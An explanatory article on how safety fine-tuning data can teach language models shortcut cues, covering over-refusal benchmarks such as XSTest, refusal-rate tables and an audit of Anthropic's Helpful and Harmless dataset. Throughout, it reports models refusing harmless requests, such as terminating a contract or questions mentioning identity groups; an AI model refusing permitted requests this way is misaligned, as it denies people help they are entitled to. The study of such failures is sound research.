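# Checking whether safety fine-tuning data teaches the distinctions its designers intended

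## What is safety fine-tuning data meant to teach, and how can a model learn something else?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model on examples chosen to make it refuse harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Developers do this before releasing a chat model because a model trained only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. The people who design the examples want the model to learn an intended distinction, usually whether answering a request would lead to harm. But training supplies only prompts and responses, so the model may learn a simpler rule that fits them but departs from the intended distinction on other inputs. Such a rule is called a shortcut, and a surface feature that a shortcut can rely on, such as a word, phrase or format, is called a cue. For example, a model that refuses whenever a prompt contains "kill" will refuse to help a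 programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and it may help a burglar who words the question mildly.

### From base model to refusals

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI trained the base of its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A base model continues text and tends not to decline requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag report refusal rates near zero for the base models they tested (*How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026).

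The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and train the model to reproduce those responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the response. Nothing in the formula refers to harm. A refusal is one more text to reproduce, and whatever made the designers choose it stays outside the calculation.

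In one refusal example from *Safety-Tuned Llamas* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the prompt is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The response apologises, explains that an AI language model cannot give information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal. Helpful examples also pair a prompt with a response. In WildJailbreak, a public training set introduced in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), one prompt is a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi, which calls for ordinary kitchen advice. Safety examples usually make up a small part of the fine-tuning data. In the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, 89,642 of 2,268,468 examples came from safety datasets, about 4%.

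Preference training often follows, and it teaches by comparison: the model gets two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. The older method trains a separate reward model on such comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the reward model. Let r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x), where p_ref belongs to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

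−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

where σ is the logistic function and the constant β governs how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

What a pair teaches therefore depends on how its two responses differ. Neuwinger and colleagues built pairs that contrast refusing with answering. They sampled several answers to each prompt from their fine-tuned model and had a judge (a program, usually another language model) decide whether each was a refusal or harmful. For a harmful prompt, they preferred a refusal to an unsafe answer, and made a pair only if the model had produced both. For a harmless prompt, they preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal, and instructed the model to refuse if it had not already done so. After supervised fine-tuning the model hardly ever complied with harmful prompts, so they ended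 up with 5,088 pairs for harmful prompts and 53,184 for harmless ones. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, whatever the prompt. About 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets, but this procedure does not guarantee that a pair contrasts a refusal with compliance.

### Four kinds of example

A full design includes every combination of two properties: whether a request is harmful, and whether the user asks it plainly or wraps it in an elaborate framing, such as a role-play, a fictional research project or a coded vocabulary. Users who try to get past a model's refusals, which is called jailbreaking, often use such framings. The WildJailbreak dataset contains all four combinations, with about 262,000 examples.

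| | Plain request | Elaborate framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful: refuse** | 50,050 examples, such as a request for a list of undercover operatives working abroad | 82,728 examples, such as an invented memory-recovery study that needs a named patient's therapy records |
| **Harmless: answer** | 50,050 examples, such as the question about sushi | 78,706 examples, such as a game with code words that asks why left-handed people face bias at work |

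The harmless examples in this table are benign look-alikes, which share wording, topic or format with harmful prompts. Without the plain look-alikes, a model could learn to refuse any prompt with sensitive words, and without the framed ones, it could learn to refuse any prompt with a jailbreak framing. Some current models behave as if they had learned to refuse based on framing. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, refused 3.5% of plain harmless look-alikes in one test set and 31.1% of harmless requests inside jailbreak framings, though something else could explain the difference.

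A dataset that fills all four cells can still contain other cues that a model might learn. The same researchers added 25,103 short harmless requests of the "Write…" or "Explain…" type to their own training mix because the safety data otherwise paired short task requests "almost only with refusals". Without these requests, a model could have learned to refuse short commands.

### How the same examples can fit several rules

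Suppose a safety fine-tuning dataset contains six prompts. The designers want the model to refuse three of them: "How do I shoot my neighbour?", "How do I kill my boss?" and "How do I execute a hostage?" They want it to answer the other three: "How do I bake bread?", "How do I mend a bicycle tyre?" and "What is the capital of Peru?" The intended rule is to refuse when the user means to hurt someone, but refusing whenever the prompt contains "shoot", "kill" or "execute" would also give the right response to all six prompts.

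The two rules also have the same training loss. Suppose each response is a single choice between refusing and answering, and a model following either rule gives probability 0.99 to the choice its rule dictates. Each correct choice then adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss, so the total over the six prompts is about 0.06 under either rule. Since the loss doesn't favor either rule, which one the model learns depends on factors outside the six examples, such as which features the base model already represents and how quickly it learns to use each one during training.

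A contrast pair is two nearly identical inputs that call for different responses under the intended distinction. Suppose we add three to the data: shooting a stranger and shooting a photo, killing a person and killing a Python process, executing a prisoner and executing a plan. The word rule now makes three errors, all on the harmless halves, and each adds −ln 0.01, about 4.6, to the loss. The harmful halves don't help separate the two rules, since the model refuses them under both. A fourth pair contains no alarming word: "How do I get into my own house without a key?" and the same question about a neighbour's house. Under the word rule the model answers both, so the fourth error is helping with a break-in.

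| Rule | Six original prompts | With three pairs (12 prompts) | With the fourth pair (14 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse on an alarming word | 0 errors, loss 0.06 | 3 errors, loss 13.9 | 4 errors, loss 18.5 |
| Refuse on harmful intent | 0 errors, loss 0.06 | 0 errors, loss 0.12 | 0 errors, loss 0.14 |
| Refuse on any mention of another person | 0 errors, loss 0.06 | 0 errors, loss 0.12 | 0 errors, loss 0.14 |

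The rule in the last row, refusing any prompt that mentions another person, fits the set perfectly because every harmful prompt happens to mention one and no harmless prompt does. A model that learned this rule would also refuse to explain how to comfort a bereaved boss. Contrast pairs eliminate the shortcuts their designers anticipated, but an unanticipated shortcut can still fit every pair. A real model may not follow any of these rules consistently. Its refusals may depend partly on a prompt's words and partly on its meaning.

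### Two errors, and why one rate is not enough

The word rule led to both possible kinds of mistake. Over-refusal, also called false refusal or exaggerated safety, means refusing a request that the designers wanted answered. Harmful compliance means answering a request that they wanted refused. Developers track both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, uses the terms false refusal rate and violation rate, and describes a dataset of "borderline" prompts meant to teach the model to distinguish requests it should answer from requests it should refuse.

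A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so a low rate of harmful compliance doesn't show which rule a model has learned. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its over-refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2% to 74%.

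Finished models can also comply with harmful requests at the same rate but refuse harmless ones at very different rates. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each complied with 0.4% of a set of translated harmful requests. On harmless prompts built from the same templates, Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% and GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. However, human raters endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so many of the refusals counted as over-refusal may be defensible.

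Reporting both error rates helps only if the harmless test prompts resemble the harmful ones. The word rule makes neither kind of error on the six original prompts of the invented dataset.

### The first measurements

Meta's developers ran into this problem while training Llama 2. They kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 0.9 million examples and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million (*Llama 2*, 2023). False refusals became more common as the safety data grew, mostly on borderline prompts containing words such as "bomb".

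*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test. The team wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some types use a dangerous word in an innocent sense, such as homonyms ("a can of coke") and figures of speech ("killing time"). Others keep the violent meaning but make it harmless through the target or setting, such as killing weeds or building a weapon in Minecraft. The remaining types cover definitions, historical events, private details of public bodies and of fictional characters, and two kinds of nonsense question about discrimination. The team then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, mainly to catch models that do well on the safe prompts by answering everything.

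Three of the researchers read the responses and classified each as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers replies that refuse and then answer anyway. The table gives full and partial refusals as percentages. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

| Model (2023) | Safe prompts: full + partial | Unsafe prompts: full + partial |
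|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Röttger and colleagues diagnosed "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models responded to particular words and phrases rather than to the whole prompt. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta had not published it.

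In one of the paper's own transcripts, Llama 2 was asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty and declined to advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the game context but still refuses, which doesn't quite fit the diagnosis of a bare keyword rule. Removing the system prompt also cut Llama 2's full refusals on safe prompts from 38% to 14% with no change to the trained model, so training data cannot be the whole explanation of any single refusal rate.

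Later models do much better on prompts of this style. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to 340 safe prompts in twelve types. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of them, and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. However, Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a prompt type does not demonstrate a general strength, even though failing one does demonstrate a specific weakness.

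Whereas XSTest measured finished models, Bianchi and colleagues, who included several XSTest researchers, varied the amount of safety data used in training. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, and found similar results with two other models. Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 substantially reduced harmfulness, with no measurable loss on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

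They also found that models whose safety examples were questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as commands. Some of the learned refusal evidently depended on how the request was phrased.

The result at 2,000 examples probably had more to do with what the examples contained than with how many there were. The added prompts all came from a collection of attempts to elicit harmful output, and most of the responses were refusals, so adding examples also made sensitive wording a better predictor of refusal. Bianchi and colleagues speculated that the training set held too few examples like those in XSTest. Later evidence supports that explanation, since a model trained on 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmless, refused XSTest's safe prompts about as often as a model trained without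 those examples.

Both this explanation and the XSTest diagnosis are claims about training data, and researchers have four main ways to test such claims. In a data audit, they read, count or classify the training examples. In a data ablation, they retrain the model without a chosen part of the data and compare it with a model trained on all of it. In response rewriting, they keep the prompts and change the replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, compares models trained only on statements of refusal with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. In training data attribution, they estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, such as a particular refusal.

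## What can be found by reading and counting the labelled examples?

A data audit requires the fewest resources of the four checks, only the examples and people to read them carefully. It can find wrong labels, a rule too vague to apply, and cues that happen to separate the refused prompts from the answered ones, but it can't show whether a trained model uses those cues.

### The procedure

An auditor starts by writing down the intended distinction as a rule that a stranger could apply. "Refuse harmful requests" is too loose. A usable rule lists the harms that count and how likely or serious they must be. It also states whether a label describes the prompt, the response, or the two together. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public safety dataset that labels the question and response together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. In a dataset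 that labels only prompts, the same question is labelled harmful whatever the response. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared the labels of existing safety datasets with judgements under a different written policy, and such differences were among the main reasons labels flipped.

The auditor next draws a random sample to get an unbiased estimate for the whole dataset, then adds extra examples from small categories to catch problems that the random sample would probably miss. Readers relabel these examples without seeing the existing labels. If the label describes the prompt, the auditor also hides the response, because a reader who sees a refusal may conclude that the prompt deserved one. At least two readers should label some of the same examples.

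Raw agreement between readers can mislead. Suppose two readers each call 90% of prompts harmless without looking at them. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of examples on which the readers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two careless readers.

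The auditor also compares the refused examples with the answered ones, counting words, topics, lengths and formats. This step is necessary because a single example may not reveal a cue. For instance, the opening word "Write" can become a cue for refusal when nearly all prompts that begin with it are refused, as in the training mix that Neuwinger and colleagues had to correct.

### How many clean examples rule out a rare defect?

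If a defect affects a share p of the data, the chance of finding none in n random examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that the sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

An auditor who reads 300 examples and finds none with a given defect can say with 95% confidence that the defect affects less than about 1% of the data. In Olmo 3 Think's supervised data, which has roughly 90,000 safety examples, that could still leave up to about 900 with the defect. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or about 90 examples, would require reading 3,000 examples without finding the defect.

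The formula assumes that readers recognise the defect whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/n. The formula also covers only defects within single examples, not an imbalance in the number of examples of each kind.

### The log-odds between a cue and a label

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 refused prompts and 1,000 answered ones and counts how many contain the word "kill". The numbers here are invented.

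| | Contains "kill" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | 120 | 880 |
| **Answered** | 15 | 985 |

Among prompts with the word, the odds of refusal are 120 to 15, or 8. Among the rest, they are 880 to 985, or about 0.89. The ratio of these odds is 8.95, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is 2.19. Zero would mean no association, and a negative value would mean that prompts with the word are answered more often than the rest. The standard error is the square root of the sum 1/120 + 1/880 + 1/15 + 1/985, or 0.28, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.65 to 2.74. The whole interval is well above zero, so the association is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

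An auditor who tests 10,000 words this way should expect about 500 to pass a 5% significance test by chance. Auditors usually address this by finding candidate words in one half of the data and checking them in the other. The same calculation works for any yes-or-no feature, such as whether a prompt ends in a question mark or runs past 50 words.

A cue can have a large log-odds ratio and still explain little of the data. A rule that refuses every prompt with "kill" and answers the rest gets 120 + 985 of the 2,000 labels right, or 55%, against 50% for guessing, because few prompts contain the word. To measure how well a model could predict the labels from many weak or rare cues combined, the auditor needs a classifier.

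### What a classifier can do with part of the input

An auditor can hide an essential part of the input in every example and test whether a classifier can still predict the label. The auditor trains a new classifier on what remains and tests it on held-out examples cut down in the same way. If it scores higher than always guessing the most common label would, the visible part of the input contains cues to the label.

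Researchers developed this test on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who built SNLI, a large dataset for the task, were each shown a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

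The workers often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was sleeping. To write something the premise implied, they made the premise vaguer, for example by changing a dog into an "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose one worked example used both "animals" and "outdoors". Length was also a clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were of the "neither" kind. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove them, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on model-written data as well.

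With preference pairs, it is natural to hide the prompt from the classifier. If the classifier can still pick the preferred response, a model could learn to favour a style of reply, such as an apology, whatever the user wanted. Prompt labels are harder to test this way, because a prompt's words are legitimate evidence of harm. Even on a perfect dataset, a classifier that sees only a prompt's vocabulary should beat chance, since people planning burglaries use different words from people baking bread. The auditor must either limit the classifier to features that the written rule treats as irrelevant, such as length or punctuation, or run the test only on harmful prompts and their benign look-alikes.

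High accuracy doesn't identify the cue, either. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes one way to narrow it down. A second classifier, given mainly simple word features, predicted with over 78% accuracy which hypotheses the hypothesis-only model would be confident about. High accuracy also doesn't prove that a model trained on complete inputs relies on the cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Testing that requires an intervention, such as changing only the cue.

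Low accuracy is even easier to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI that passes the partial-input test even though a classifier can solve it with a shortcut. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, but each pair of code words matched exactly one label. A classifier that saw only one of the sentences could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could score 100% by using the code words and ignoring what the sentences meant.

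The same thing could happen in safety data. Suppose the refused prompts are questions about people and commands about objects, and the answered prompts are commands about people and questions about objects, with equal numbers of all four kinds. Format and subject together then predict every label without any notion of harm, although neither predicts anything alone.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which should be little help to a person, raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the examples that had looked free of cues. Given only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun, "camera", it correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training examples paired premises about children smiling at cameras with hypotheses about crying.

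Deleting the examples that contain a cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues note that if an auditor removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will remain mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. They suggest balancing a cue across the labels instead. For the invented counts above, that would mean adding benign look-alikes that contain "kill".

### The Helpful and Harmless dataset

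The most thorough published audit of this kind examines a dataset from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two candidate replies at each turn. For the helpful half of the data, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so the "preferred" response in that half is the one the worker rejected. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping that workers' different intuitions would produce varied data.

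*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset after more than 1,000 papers had cited it and developers had trained over 200 models on it. The auditors read 400 conversations from the harmless half to work out a set of categories, then labelled a random tenth of that half, about 4,200 conversations, according to what the preferred response did.

| Category | Share | What the preferred response did |
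|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to perform: produced nonsense, repeated the question or said it did not understand |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or insulted a group; the alternative was worse |

In one harmful case, a user who claimed to be a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply proposed accusing the man of an earlier killing. The preferred reply asked whether the detective had any homeless friends to choose from.

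With 4,200 conversations, sampling error on the 11.8% is only about one percentage point either way. The readers' judgement is a bigger source of doubt. The auditors labelled the conversations themselves, with one reader for each. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, kappa was 0.50, which at these category sizes means agreement on roughly 70% of conversations. But the category totals barely changed, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out and the totals are more reliable than any single label.

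*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using automatic scoring. The preferred responses scored only slightly better on harmlessness than the rejected ones, and a worrying number were toxic.

The auditors also counted words and topics. Apart from small talk between worker and model, the two halves had no topic in common. The helpful half was about cooking, history and holidays. The harmless half was about piracy, relationships and alcohol, and contained many slurs and words about crime. Of 50 terms for social groups, "old", "young" and "American" were relatively more common in the helpful half, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless half. Grouping the provoking prompts by similarity produced clusters for topics such as theft, drugs and violence, and one for prompts that weren't provoking, such as a question about the noises dinosaurs made.

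### Does the imbalance explain the refusals?

Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that a model trained on this data would learn to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of harm. To test this, they chose three older base models because these had had little or no safety training. They trained the models on three versions of the data: the helpful half alone (118,263 examples), the full dataset (160,800), and the full dataset without any prompt containing one of the 50 identity terms (154,076). They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by DPO. They then sampled 25 replies to every XSTest prompt and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

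The table gives the percentage of refusals for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Helpful half only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The harmless half clearly teaches refusal, since models trained without it almost never refuse. The evidence about identity terms is weaker. Removing them cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by 10.6 points, but it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts by 12.1 points. The log-odds ratio between a prompt being unsafe and the model refusing it measures how well refusals track harm, regardless of how common refusals are. Removing the terms barely changed this ratio for GPT-2 (from 1.13 to 1.17), raised it for OPT (from 1.56 to 1.68) and lowered it for Pythia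 (from 1.43 to 1.14), which also refused slightly more safe prompts. GPT-2 seems to have become less likely to refuse in general, without getting better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

The size of GPT-2's improvement supports the same conclusion. Only 25 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts focus on identity groups. Even if the model had gone from refusing all of those to refusing none, its refusal rate on the safe prompts would have fallen by just 10 points. It fell by more than that, so at least some of the drop must have come from prompts about other things.

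The auditors also ran a more direct test, inserting each of the 50 terms into XSTest's question templates about discrimination. On the safe versions, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but 20% of those that used "older" and 30% of those that used "young". The templates were the same for every term, so the term itself must have made the difference. Refusals fell for almost every term after filtering. These results are good evidence that the trained model used identity terms as a cue to refuse. They don't establish how much of that cue came from the imbalance, because the base model may already have linked some groups with sensitive subjects, and a general decline in refusing would also lower the rate for nearly every term.

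The filtering experiment lacks a control. The filter removed 6,724 examples, and those from the harmless half would have taught refusal whether or not they mentioned a group. A fair comparison would delete as many examples from each half as the filter did, choosing only examples without identity terms, and then retrain.

Some of the "refusals" also expressed confusion rather than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised, said it didn't understand and asked for a rephrasing. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful half. Because 44.5% of the preferred "harmless" responses were failures to perform, the models had many expressions of confusion to imitate, and a phrase search counts those imitations as refusals made out of caution.

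### Were the labels ever meant to mark good responses?

In the dataset's defence, its labels are relative by design. The workers judged which of two replies was worse, so the other reply need not be good. A reward model trained on these comparisons only has to learn which reply is more harmful, and it can learn that from a pair of bad replies. The approach worked to a degree. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the model trained on both halves of the dataset was significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

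This is a fair answer to anyone who reads 43.7% as an error rate, but it doesn't cover every use of the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which was the first stage of the auditors' own retraining, treats each one as an example to imitate. Duan and colleagues argue that DPO has a similar weakness, because it can reinforce a preferred response that is harmful. Whether a label is correct therefore depends partly on the training method, and auditors should state which method they are assuming.

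Bai and colleagues themselves warned that the design was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". Workers always steered the conversation towards the worse reply, so the data gave the model few examples of skilful responses to harmful requests. The team wanted the model to learn something like hostage negotiation, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They recommended that others have workers choose the better reply.

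BeaverTails, which followed a year later, separates absolute labels from rankings. Annotators first mark each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers to each question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Safe answers must rank above unsafe ones. However, the absolute labels only help developers who use them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that training on BeaverTails produced an unsafe model, so the study kept only the questions, for testing.

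### Does the trade-off come from the data or from the aims?

Many developers believe that making a model safer means accepting some over-refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset and found that half mention such a trade-off. They think it results from poor data and oversimplified objectives, and that the field wrongly treats it as unavoidable.

Some argue that the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness themselves conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller answer is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless, and improving the data would not make either reply the best on both counts. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that such conflicts exist.

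But most complaints about over-refusal concern a different sort of prompt. When a user asks how to terminate a contract, helpfulness and harmlessness both favour answering, so a trade-off between them can't explain a refusal. The training data is a more likely cause. Bai and colleagues, who made the dataset, report that some of their early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to over-training for harmlessness, because a stock "I can't answer that" scored well on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and was easier to learn than being useful. Giving the helpfulness prompts a larger share of training partly fixed the problem.

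Model size also matters. Reward models trained on only one half of the data scored far below chance on the other, while larger models trained on both halves did better on both than smaller ones. Some of the apparent trade-off in small models may therefore reflect their limited ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Reasonable people weigh the risk differently for borderline prompts that fall between the serial killer and the contract, and for those the aims will still conflict even with perfect data and a very capable model.

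### Errors, disagreement and vague definitions

When a second reader disagrees with the original labeller, one of them may have made a mistake, the case may be a close one, or the rule may not cover it. The auditor can often tell which by showing both readers the example again next to the written rule. They will agree this time if the cause was a mistake. If they still disagree, the rule needs revising.

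All of these occurred in the Helpful and Harmless data. In early rounds, some workers got confused about which reply to pick while also trying to provoke harm, and recorded the wrong one. Harm was left undefined, and the examples ranged from violent crime to the question of what someone eating alphabet soup would write. One auditor considered a reply expressing reservations about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, while another considered it acceptable.

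The table compares published agreement figures. The kappas in the first four rows follow from the percentages if readers use each label about as often as it appears in the data. In the last row, the percentage follows from the kappa.

| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers: which reply is better | about 63% | 0.26 |
| BeaverTails: which answer is more helpful | 62.4% | 0.25 |
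| BeaverTails: which answer is less harmful | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails: safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| Helpful and Harmless audit: three categories | about 70% | 0.50 |

A written definition seems to help people decide whether an answer is safe, but it seems to help much less with ranking answers. The BeaverTails annotators had a definition, yet they agreed on rankings no more often than Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had without one. Many pairs probably contain two answers of about the same quality, which no definition can make easy to rank. More detailed labelling also causes problems. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, a successor to BeaverTails, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) moved to 19 categories with three levels of severity and had AI help with the labelling, but they still found that differences between annotators made the category labels inconsistent.

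The damage done by wrong labels depends on which prompts are mislabelled. If a share q of the training examples for some kind of prompt are refusals, the loss is lowest when the model refuses that kind of prompt with probability q. If labellers get a random 10% of prompts wrong, the best-fitting model therefore refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, so it still mostly follows the intended rule. But if harmless prompts that mention a religion make up 5% of the data, and labellers wrongly mark 60% of those for refusal and make no other mistakes, the best-fitting model refuses most harmless questions about religion, even though the overall error rate is only 3%. The second dataset would look better in an audit that reports only the overall error rate, so auditors should break errors down by topic and by cue.

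### When every label agrees and the line is still wrong

Suppose a written rule requires refusing any question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, because someone might use the answer to harm themselves. The labellers apply the rule correctly, and an auditor who relabels a sample by the same rule gets a kappa of 1, with no errors and no vague cases. The trained model then refuses to answer a parent whose toddler has just got into the medicine cabinet. If the rule's designers would want that parent to get an answer, the rule is wrong, but the audit could not detect this because it only compared the labels with the rule.

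The audit only compares labels with other labels or with the text of the examples. Kappa measures how much readers agree, and log-odds and classifiers measure whether labels go with particular features. None of these figures measures what happens to people after the model replies. If the rule's authors, the labellers and the auditor share a mistake, no comparison will reveal it. A larger sample would only make the estimate of agreement more precise.

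The Helpful and Harmless audit has this kind of limit. Chehbouni and colleagues chose not to challenge the workers' idea of what was harmful, and checked whether the preferred response declined to engage. By that standard, a refusal to discuss alphabet soup could count as acceptable, even though it would teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

An auditor needs a standard from outside the dataset to find a misplaced line. They can relabel the sample under another organisation's policy, or ask people who know the consequences, such as poison-control nurses in the painkiller case. The examples whose labels change show where the two standards disagree. Counting examples can't settle which standard is right, because that requires an argument about harms and benefits.

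## Does a lopsided pattern in the data become the rule the model follows?

A model adopts some cues that predict its training labels but ignores others, even some that predict them very well. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten cues they found in MNLI, a dataset for the same premise-and-hypothesis task as SNLI. After training on MNLI, the small language model BERT relied on nine of them, and the similar but more thoroughly pretrained RoBERTa relied on six. When a premise contained "always" or "every" and its hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction label were ten times higher, yet neither model relied on this pattern.

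*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers an intuition for why training may favour cues such as words and formats. These are easier to detect than harmful intent, so a model can learn them first. Once they have brought the loss close to zero, the model has little error left from which to learn anything harder. In the worst case, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warned, a model's decisions may depend entirely on an accidental feature of the dataset. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that the outcome depends on the model as well as the data, so an auditor has to test each trained model.

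### From contrast sets to cue flips

The test relies on small, controlled edits. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this old idea into a general method. A contrast set extends the contrast pair to any number of inputs close to an original test input, each with its own correct label, which usually differs from the original's. A model is consistent on a set only if it labels every member correctly.

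Experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. One dataset tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is true of two photographs, and the experts made edits such as changing "dogs" to "cats". A model that scored 76.4% on the original examples scored 61.1% on the edited ones, and got every example right in 30.1% of the sets. On film reviews, a model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, which suggests that the edits didn't simply make the task harder.

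A contrast set edits examples to change the right answer while keeping most of the wording, so a model that follows the wording fails to change its decision. To test whether a model relies on a specific cue, an auditor changes that cue without changing the right answer. If the model relies on the cue, it changes its decision when it shouldn't.

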